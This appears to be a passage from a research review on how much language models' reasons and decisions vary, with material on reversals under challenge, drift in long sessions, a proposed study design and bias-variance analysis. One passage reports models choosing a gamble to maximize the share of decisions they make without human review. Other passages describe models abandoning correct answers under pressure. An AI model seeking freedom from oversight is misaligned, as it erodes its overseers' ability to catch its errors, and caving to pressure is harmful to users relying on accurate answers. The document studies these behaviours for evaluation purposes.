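Hu and Qu's predictor is the closest to dispersion. When a model answers with a single letter, the probability of its top letter equals the agreement score it would get from unlimited samples at temperature 1. The median AUROC of 0.62 therefore suggests that even a perfect measurement of variation in conclusions would only weakly predict reversals, at least for small models that answer without a reasoning trace. AUROC also varied widely between combinations of model and dataset.

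When a model's first answer had a probability above 0.99, the unattributed lines still reversed it 52 to 70 percent of the time. A model that gives one answer 99 percent of the time scores that answer at least 4.6 units above any other, so the lines must have shifted the gap by more than that. The argument for using dispersion as a warning rests on the assumption that the shift is about one unit. Dispersion may still predict which decisions change under weak influences, such as a request to double-check, even if it fails under strong ones. Testing this would require reporting the AUROC separately for each strength of challenge.

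Dutta and Moharir show that repetition can be misleading. Their judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when asked the same question again, but reversed 49 percent after a challenge that favoured the other reply. The judges ran at temperature zero, so the study shows only that a verdict repeated under greedy decoding can still be reversed when challenged. It doesn't show whether sampled runs would have revealed the weak verdicts. The figures for disagreement between judges are also uncertain, since the judges disagreed on only 17 of the 100 pairs.

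How often the judge reversed its verdict in that study depended heavily on the form of the challenge. When Dutta and Moharir chose which reply to favour regardless of the judge's first verdict, the reversal rate was 19.4 percent instead of 49 percent. In a series of three challenges, 10.2 percent of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0 percent after an appeal to experts, and 18.6 percent after an argument based on evidence. An evaluator who checked only after the third challenge would have missed more than half of the reversals present after the second.

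Hedging appears in the model's own writing, so it is closer to stated reasons than a probability is. Nikeghbal and colleagues found more hedging words in the first answers that models later abandoned, but they took only one answer per question, at temperature zero and with reasoning switched off. Subject matter may also explain part of the association. Reversal rates averaged 20.9 percent for elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent for moral disputes, and models probably also hedge more about moral disputes. Comparing questions within each subject, one model at a time, would be more informative.

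The difference in Li and colleagues' data is small enough to be chance. Of the 193 answers in each third, about 18 were reversed in the least confident third and about 12 in the most confident. They measured the model's confidence by the probability of its final answer sentence, and most values were close to 93 percent. As in Althoubi's tests, answer probability doesn't measure how often the model's reasoning would lead to a different answer. Sampling several whole traces would have measured this.

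### Accumulated context

In a long session, the model rereads its own earlier output at every turn. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested one effect of this by presenting the same wrong argument with no source and with a note saying that the model had written it in an earlier session. The note increased reversals in all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

A model can therefore change course because of text already in its context. If the valve assistant writes at turn 5 that the missing test is probably a filing error, it may defer to that remark at turn 50. The text can even be about a different task, as Ding and colleagues found with unrelated coding sessions.

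Lee and Park (2026) argue in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* that instability over several turns comes mainly from the state a model builds up, and very little from random sampling. They tested 26 models on eight everyday decisions facing Korean students. Their prompting method makes a model sort its information into facts, inferences and feelings before it chooses an action and gives a reason. One author has filed patent applications on parts of the method.

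In a test of 12 newer models that used this method, Lee and Park compared the actions chosen in two successive turns. When the second turn started with no earlier context, the action differed in 38.5 percent of matched pairs. When the second prompt included the model's first answer, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. Lee and Park also held an earlier answer fixed and repeated the next turn, and the models chose the same action nearly every time. They conclude that randomness within the model is negligible once the state is fixed.

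Agreement between the repeated turns does not rule out sampling as the source of the instability. A model's first answer contains its chosen action and reason, so the repeated turns may show only that the model copies a decision already in its context. The 38.5 percent rate comes from unlinked turns, so it measures disagreement between separate samples. Chance may have affected the first answer, and holding that answer fixed would then hide the effect. A low temperature would also make the repeated turns agree.

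A better design would create many session histories and draw many decisions from each. If $Y$ is 1 when the assistant reports the false record and $S$ is the history up to that point, the variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

The variance in a model's decisions has two parts, variation among decisions from the same history and variation between histories. Suppose an evaluator runs the same scripted session 20 times and draws ten decisions at the end of each. In 12 sessions the model decides to report all ten times, and in the other eight it never does. The total variance is 0.24, and all of it lies between histories. A test that fixed the history would therefore find no randomness. But every session had the same script, so apart from rounding effects on the server, only sampling could have made the histories differ.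 To measure the influence of different inputs, the evaluator would also need to vary the script.

Sampling and accumulated state can therefore be two stages of the same process, in which an early chance difference stays in the context and shapes what follows. If the instability arises this way, variation across samples that each start with an empty context may predict disagreement between sessions fairly well, but be of little use for predicting changes of position within a session.

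Lee and Park also came close to testing variation in reasons by using an embedding model to measure how similar repeated answers were, including the facts and reasons in them. The answers were slightly less alike in the condition where decisions were much steadier. Average similarity was 0.966 when 6.9 percent of pairs disagreed about the action, and 0.974 when 38.5 percent did. Some models gave very similar answers from run to run but still changed their action often when they saw their earlier answer.

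This result counts against using text similarity as a warning sign, but it is weak evidence about reasons because it compares two ways of prompting rather than situations with more and less varied reasons. Nearly all the similarity scores were also close to the maximum. Coding the reasons in the same answers would be a better test, although two or three turns are still much shorter than a long deployment.

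### The missing study

None of these studies measures variation in reasons and then follows the same situations through a long interaction. No such direct test seems to have been published, although new work appears quickly in this field and one could easily have been missed.

The study could use several hundred workplace situations like the valve case, each with at least two plausible actions. For every situation, the evaluator would draw 20 short traces, code the reasons and calculate the two entropies. The evaluator would use another 100 runs to measure how often the model initially chooses its main action. The evaluator would then run five sessions of 50 turns, in which the model handles ordinary work related to the situation, and draw 20 decisions at the end of each session.

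A situation could count as inconsistent if the rate moves by at least 30 percentage points in two or more of the five sessions. If nothing has drifted, chance would produce this in fewer than 1 percent of situations, even when the model is evenly divided between two actions. Dispersion therefore wouldn't appear to predict inconsistency merely because divided answers vary more by chance. Some sessions could contain neutral filler of the same length, to show whether any drift comes from the content or only from the amount of text.

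The number of situations depends on how strongly variation in reasons predicts the outcome. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84}{\pi(1-\pi)\,\beta^2\,(1-R^2)\,\lambda}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of situations that become inconsistent, and $\beta$ is the log odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation rise in the true variation of reasons. $R^2$ is the share of that variation explained by difficulty and the entropy of conclusions. The reliability $\lambda$ is the correlation between scores from two separate sets of traces for the same situations. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports a correlation of 0.66 between two halves of its runs for tool sequences, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess for $\lambda$. The table also assumes that $\pi$ is 0.25, $R^2$ is 0.3, and a forecast without reasons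 has an AUROC of 0.70.

| Odds ratio per standard deviation | AUROC with reasons added | Situations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.70 | 1,710 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 520 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 180 |

Even an odds ratio of 2 would raise the AUROC by only about 0.03. The study should therefore report the coefficient as well as the AUROC, because reasons could have an effect that hardly improves the ranking. A null result from 50 situations would be very weak evidence that reasons have no effect. With 520 situations, the design requires about 245,000 model calls, more than half of them for turns in the long sessions.

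That budget covers one model, and the result might not carry over to others. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' cross-model test, the identity of the challenged model explained 76.7 percent of the variance in reversal rates. Pooling situations from several models could therefore produce a high AUROC only because one model gives more varied reasons and also reverses more often. Testing whether models with more varied reasons reverse more often would require many models, since with seven, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant.

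A simpler first step would be to add sampled traces to an existing challenge test. Li and colleagues' protocol already has separate later outcomes, and its questions have known answers, which makes difficulty easier to estimate. Claude 4.5 reversed on about half of the 664 questions it answered correctly. With the same assumptions and an odds ratio of 1.5, testing it would take about 390 questions, fewer than those 664. GPT-OSS reversed on only 30 of 621, so the same test would take about 2,100.

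## Deciding what high or low variation means

Until someone runs that study, an evaluator has to interpret the variation in the valve traces without knowing how well it predicts later behaviour. High variation can come from a model that has several good reasons for what it does, and low variation can come from a model that makes the same mistake every time.

### Dispersion without drift, and drift without dispersion

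Suppose a model chooses between actions A and B, and an evaluator draws many decisions at turn 1 of a session and again at turn 200. The table shows how often two decisions would differ for four such models.

| Chooses A at turn 1 | Chooses A at turn 200 | Two decisions from turn 1 differ | Two decisions from turn 200 differ | One decision from each turn differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
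| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| 70% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 30% |

The model that stays at 70 percent has dispersion but no drift. The model that goes from always A to always B drifts completely but has no dispersion, so any number of runs at turn 1 would have given it a perfect agreement score. In the last row, the model's agreement score improves from 0.70 to 1.00 because its behaviour has drifted.

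An evaluator can show that drift is small but not that it is zero. If the rate is 70 percent at both turns, with 50 decisions from each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +18 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way requires about 160 decisions per turn.

Reasons can drift while the decision and the entropy both stay the same. Suppose that a model always reports the false record. At turn 1 it cites safety in 50 percent of traces, honesty in 30 percent and company rules in 20 percent, and at turn 200 the figures for safety and rules have changed places. The entropy of its reasons is 1.03 nats at both turns. The total variation distance does register the change:

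$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r |p_0(r) - p_t(r)|$$

Here $p_0(r)$ and $p_t(r)$ are the shares of reason $r$ at the two turns. The distance is 0.30, which means that 30 percent of the traces would have to change their reason to turn one distribution into the other. Two sets of 20 traces from the turn-1 distribution would differ by about 0.17 on average by chance alone, so the evaluator should compare the observed distance with the distances produced by randomly reshuffling the traces between the two turns.

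### Innocent causes of high variation

The valve assistant may give safety as its reason for reporting the record in one trace and honesty in another because both are good reasons. To test this, the evaluator can list the reasons and ask the model, in fresh runs, whether each one counts in favour of reporting. If the model accepts all of them nearly every time, the traces differ only in which reason it mentioned. If it accepts honesty in half the runs and dismisses it in the rest, its view of the case varies.

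Contradictions are a clearer warning, since "the technician forgot" and "the technician lied" can't both be true. An entailment classifier can search for such pairs, but its results don't always show why the answers conflict. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran one on answers that Olmo 3, an open model, gave about contested topics. The version trained to reason still contradicted itself across samples, but they couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different legitimate positions or incoherence.

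A near-tie between two actions also produces high dispersion. Mikaelson and colleagues illustrate this with a model choosing between a gamble and a sure amount. It always takes the sure amount when that is worth 80 percent of the gamble's expected payoff, half the time at 60 percent, and never at 40 percent. Its decisions are therefore as dispersed as possible at 60 percent and not dispersed at 40 or 80. An evaluator could test for a near-tie by changing the merits of the case in small steps, with one version in which the firm is about to scrap the boiler and others in which it heats an office or a school. If the reporting rate rises steadily with the danger and approaches 100 percent for the school, the original case was probably a close decision. If the model still splits evenly over the school, or its rate jumps up and down between versions, a near-tie does not explain the dispersion.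 Mikaelson and colleagues had to set aside the largest shift in one of their experiments, 4.12 tokens of play money for Qwen3-8B, because that model's choices did not change steadily with the sure amount.

A model's answers vary more on hard questions because there are many ways to go wrong. To check whether difficulty is causing the variation, the evaluator can add a missing fact or an intermediate result to the prompt and rerun it. If the variation falls, difficulty was at least part of the cause.

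Some questions are hard only because the prompt leaves the goal open. In three scenarios with no stated goal, Mikaelson and colleagues found that rewording the prompt moved the value a model put on a gamble by 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral about risk. In three matched scenarios where the prompt named a fixed consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the value moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. They suggest that without a stated goal, the model decides afresh in each response whether to maximize a number or show restraint. Stating the goal is therefore a good way to test whether its absence causes the variation. Variation that disappears under this test still matters, because users also leave goals unstated, and the model may then choose different goals for them at different times.

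The remaining innocent cause is wording, which looks like dispersion when an evaluator pools several versions of a prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a question about its own autonomy in 89 percent of calls when the gamble came first and in 1 percent when the sure option came first. In a pool with equal numbers of both, two random calls would disagree about refusing 50 percent of the time, but two calls with the same order would disagree only 11 percent of the time. Calculating the disagreement within each version separates the two effects. Sensitivity to order is still a fault, but it is a repeatable one. (These refusals came with a code from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they may not reflect the model's own decision at all.)

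### Stock moral language

Low variation may only reflect repeated error, as with the agents that gave the same wrong answer across repeated runs. Researchers can catch such errors with an answer key, but most value questions don't have one, so a model that uses the same lofty phrases about every case can be mistaken for a model with firm principles.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such phrases in 13 models, using six classic dilemmas, three kinds of prompt and three responses to each combination. A judge model assigned every response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It put 86 percent of responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent typically for people.

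Kasat and colleagues also report intraclass correlations above 0.90 across the dilemmas. An intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between subjects rather than within them. They interpret the high values as proof that each model reasons in nearly the same way about every dilemma. But according to their appendix, they treated the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters, so a high value shows that the models keep their positions relative to one another from one dilemma to the next. The version they name, ICC(3,1), is also unaffected by any shift that all the models share, so it wouldn't change if every model dropped two stages on the dilemma about stolen food.

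The average stage for each dilemma is better evidence, and it ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61. But a stage is a broad code, and two responses at stage 5 may give quite different reasons. The published figures are also not fully consistent, since the overall shares of the stages imply a mean of 5.12, while the six dilemma averages have a mean of 5.44. The study supports the claim that models favour high-minded language across dilemmas, but it gives little evidence of how much one model's reasons vary over repeated runs.

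Its most relevant finding for an evaluator is that GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage, although reasons and choices were broadly in line overall. Reasons of that kind may be consistent across samples and still have no effect on the decision. An evaluator can detect stock language by changing the fact on which a reason depends. If the evaluator adds to the prompt that the firm has drained and disconnected the boiler, and the trace still contains a warning about scalded workers, that warning is probably stock language.

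### One rule for every case

A model can also be consistent because it applies one simple rule and ignores everything else. In the risk benchmark, OpenAI's full-size models moved towards valuing gambles at their expected payoff over several generations. GPT-4.1 valued a gamble with an expected payoff of 10 tokens at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The sure amounts offered instead of the gamble rose one token at a time, so Mikaelson and colleagues count a switch between 9 and 10 as risk-neutral. The newer models' answers also varied less from run to run. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the two trends are related, because an expected-value calculation gives the same answer however someone asks the question.

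Two judge models classified the written reasoning, including all 13,538 responses that did not choose the option with the higher expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but gave more weight to details of the scenario. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among responses that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

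In one scenario, an AI system could accept a fixed share of decisions to make without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. In sample responses, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45%, compared that with a fixed share of 34%, and took the gamble. Claude Opus 5 accepted a fixed share of only 14%, writing that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. A steady decision like the first two can be worrying because they treated freedom from oversight as a quantity to maximize, and repeating the prompt would not reveal that their reasoning had left anything out.

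Opus 5 had the largest standard deviation of the four frontier models on the play-money gamble, which made it the least stable, although Mikaelson and colleagues call it more stable. When they discuss OpenAI's models, they conclude that stability has improved because the same score falls from one generation to the next, which confirms that a lower score means more stability.

Of the leading models, Opus 5 also responded most to context. It valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens when playing for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9.50 in all three cases. Some of Opus 5's variation is undesirable, such as the shifts when only the question's layout changed. But a ranking by standard deviation alone would favour the models that ignored who stood to lose. A better test pairs each change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the options, with one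 that should, such as who bears the risk, and checks that the model responds only to the second.

### Training that narrows outputs

A base model learns to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers and feedback, and this post-training makes its outputs less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance in meaning between them. The finished reasoning model kept 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and the finished chat model kept 34 percent. On the contested topics mentioned earlier, the reasoning model kept 22 percent.

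Some of this loss of diversity is welcome, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by comparing the diversity of all outputs with that of the correct ones. On instruction-following prompts, 83 percent of the loss remained among correct outputs, so most of it did not come from eliminating wrong answers. On a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38 percent. The two effects can't be separated this way on contested topics, because nobody can say which outputs to exclude.

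The narrowing can be hard to see in the text itself. On story prompts, the reasoning model's vocabulary became much more varied than the base model's, but the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off the reasoning did not restore the lost diversity. However, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so their results cover only final answers and do not show how much the reasons in the traces narrowed.

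*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that outputs became more varied with size in base models but less varied with size in post-trained models. Low variation in a large model's stated reasons may therefore reflect how closely it fits its post-training data rather than the quality of its judgement.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, also often reduces entropy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a recurring limitation of the method. But in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), several techniques raised entropy without a matching improvement in reasoning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains that the overall figure is ambiguous because a fall in entropy can mean that a model makes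 fewer errors, repeats itself less or has lost valid ways to solve a problem.

Training can also remove a model's ability to argue for anything but its default view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models on everyday dilemmas in which each answer expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and each training run rewarded only one side. When the training used example answers, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics that were not in the training. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer expressed the other view. Retraining on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

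These experiments were deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that the results describe commercial models. But the experiments suggest a useful test, in which the evaluator tells the valve assistant to put loyalty to colleagues first and sees whether it can argue competently for speaking to the technician. If it can, its steady decision to report is a default that it can set aside. If it can't even identify the loyal option, the agreement among its traces may show only that it can no longer consider that option.

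### Error as bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For a set of questions $q_i$,

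$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means the model repeats exactly the same errors, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent pattern.

A small example shows how the parts behave. Suppose that a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Write each answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other, and measure error by squared distance. Then

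$$\text{Bias}^2 = 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = 2p(1-p)$$

The variance is the same quantity as the pairwise disagreement $D$, the chance that two samples differ. The two parts add up to $2(1-p)$, so on a single question the incoherence is simply $p$:

| Right answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
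| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

When a model's accuracy on a single question improves from 20 to 90 percent, its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises from 0.20 to 0.90. This happens because variance falls by almost half while bias falls even faster. Over many questions, the share can also fall as the model improves, if the errors that remain are ones it makes every time.

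For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to each option and measured error with KL divergence. They report similar patterns with squared error. They drew at least 30 samples per question. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and the tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and tests of attitudes relevant to safety. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the prompt for each sample contained a different set of worked examples. The variance on these questions therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as sampling, so it isn't directly comparable with dispersion over repeats of one fixed prompt.

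Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every model and task. Part of this reflects difficulty, because models write more about hard questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half was still substantially more incoherent. Its accuracy was similar, so the higher incoherence probably does mean more variance in this case. But when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. An unusually long trace may therefore be a sign that an attempt has gone wrong rather than the cause.

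Hägele and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. They state that bias and variance both fall as models grow, so the result for hard questions doesn't mean that larger models are more erratic in absolute terms. They conclude that failures on long, difficult tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion is about the kind of errors that remain, and a reader also needs the absolute amounts of bias and variance to know how often either kind occurs.

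Bias can only be measured against a target, and in the valve case the choice of target changes the result greatly. The first assistant's 20 decisions split 80, 15 and 5 percent between reporting, speaking to the technician and silence, which gives a variance of about 0.34. If reporting is the right decision, the total error is 0.40 and incoherence is 84 percent. If speaking to the technician first is right, the total error is 1.70 and incoherence is 20 percent. The same traces can look like scatter around the right decision or like a systematic mistake, depending on a moral judgement that sampling can't provide. Hägele and colleagues had this problem with open-ended safety questions and reported only how much the answers varied. An evaluator of value questions can do the same, or choose a target, such as the firm's written policy, and calculate bias relative to that.

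### How much people vary

People also change their answers when they solve the same problem again. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni, 2026) reanalysed a study in which 100 people solved 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart and without feedback. (A syllogism asks what follows from two premises, such as "All architects are bakers" and "All chemists are bakers".) Many answers changed, but a person's two sets of answers were about 21 percent closer to each other than to another person's set, so individual habits of reasoning lasted over the week.

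Bombach and colleagues also found that an answer was more likely to last when it resembled the same person's answers to closely related problems. Each standard deviation of difference from those answers raised the odds that a wrong answer would be right a week later by 11 to 41 percent. Right answers that differed from the person's usual pattern were less likely to stay right, with odds 9 to 28 percent lower.

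This gives some indirect support to the idea that variation predicts later change. Bombach and colleagues compared related problems rather than repeats of one problem, and recorded answers rather than reasons. People can also remember a problem or think about it during the week, whereas a model that starts again from the same prompt can't. An evaluator could use a similar design by writing several cases close to the valve case, about a fire alarm or a lift inspection, and checking whether the model's decision about the valve is inconsistent with its decisions in the others.

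Zero variation is also a doubtful goal, because people's own choices vary. Mikaelson and colleagues note that when people choose between a gamble and a sure amount, they shift gradually to the sure amount as it rises, while most frontier models switch at a single step. A sharp switch makes a model easier to predict, but the model may then poorly imitate the person it is choosing for.

### Reading the result

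The table combines these explanations with the distinction between conclusions and reasons. "Steady" and "varied" have no agreed thresholds, so the evaluator should set them according to how much harm an unusual decision could do.

| Conclusions | Reasons | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | A settled and sound view | Repeated error, stock phrases, a crude rule or lost alternatives | Change a fact that should matter, and ask for the opposite view |
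| Steady | Varied | Several sound reasons for one act | Reasons that have no effect on the decision | Ask whether the model accepts each reason, and resample without it |
| Varied | Steady | A near-tie between the same considerations | A decision that doesn't follow from the stated reasons | Make the case clearer in small steps |
| Varied | Varied | A hard or incomplete question, or mixed wordings | No settled view of the case | Add the missing fact or goal, and separate the wordings |

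The first valve assistant belongs in the bottom row. The second reported in 18 of 20 traces, for a mixture of reasons, so it belongs in the row for steady conclusions and varied reasons.

Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, published the model outputs and the label for each claim along with the code, which lets other researchers check the coding. Even without such a release, a report on variation in stated reasons should include:

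- the full prompts, the number of situations and wordings, and the number of independent runs of each;
- the model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting, and whether the evaluator read full traces or summaries;
- the list of conclusions and reason codes, when the evaluator fixed it, and how well two coders agreed;
- the count of every combination of conclusion and reason, along with traces that had no readable conclusion;
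- an interval for each measure, and an upper limit for any dangerous conclusion that did not appear;
- the direction of each scale, so that nobody mistakes a large standard deviation for stability;
- the target behind any claim about bias, with the amounts of bias and variance as well as the share;
- the evidence that the coded reasons affect the decision, or a statement that nobody tested this;
- the later behaviour that the evaluator measured, if any, and how far into the interaction.
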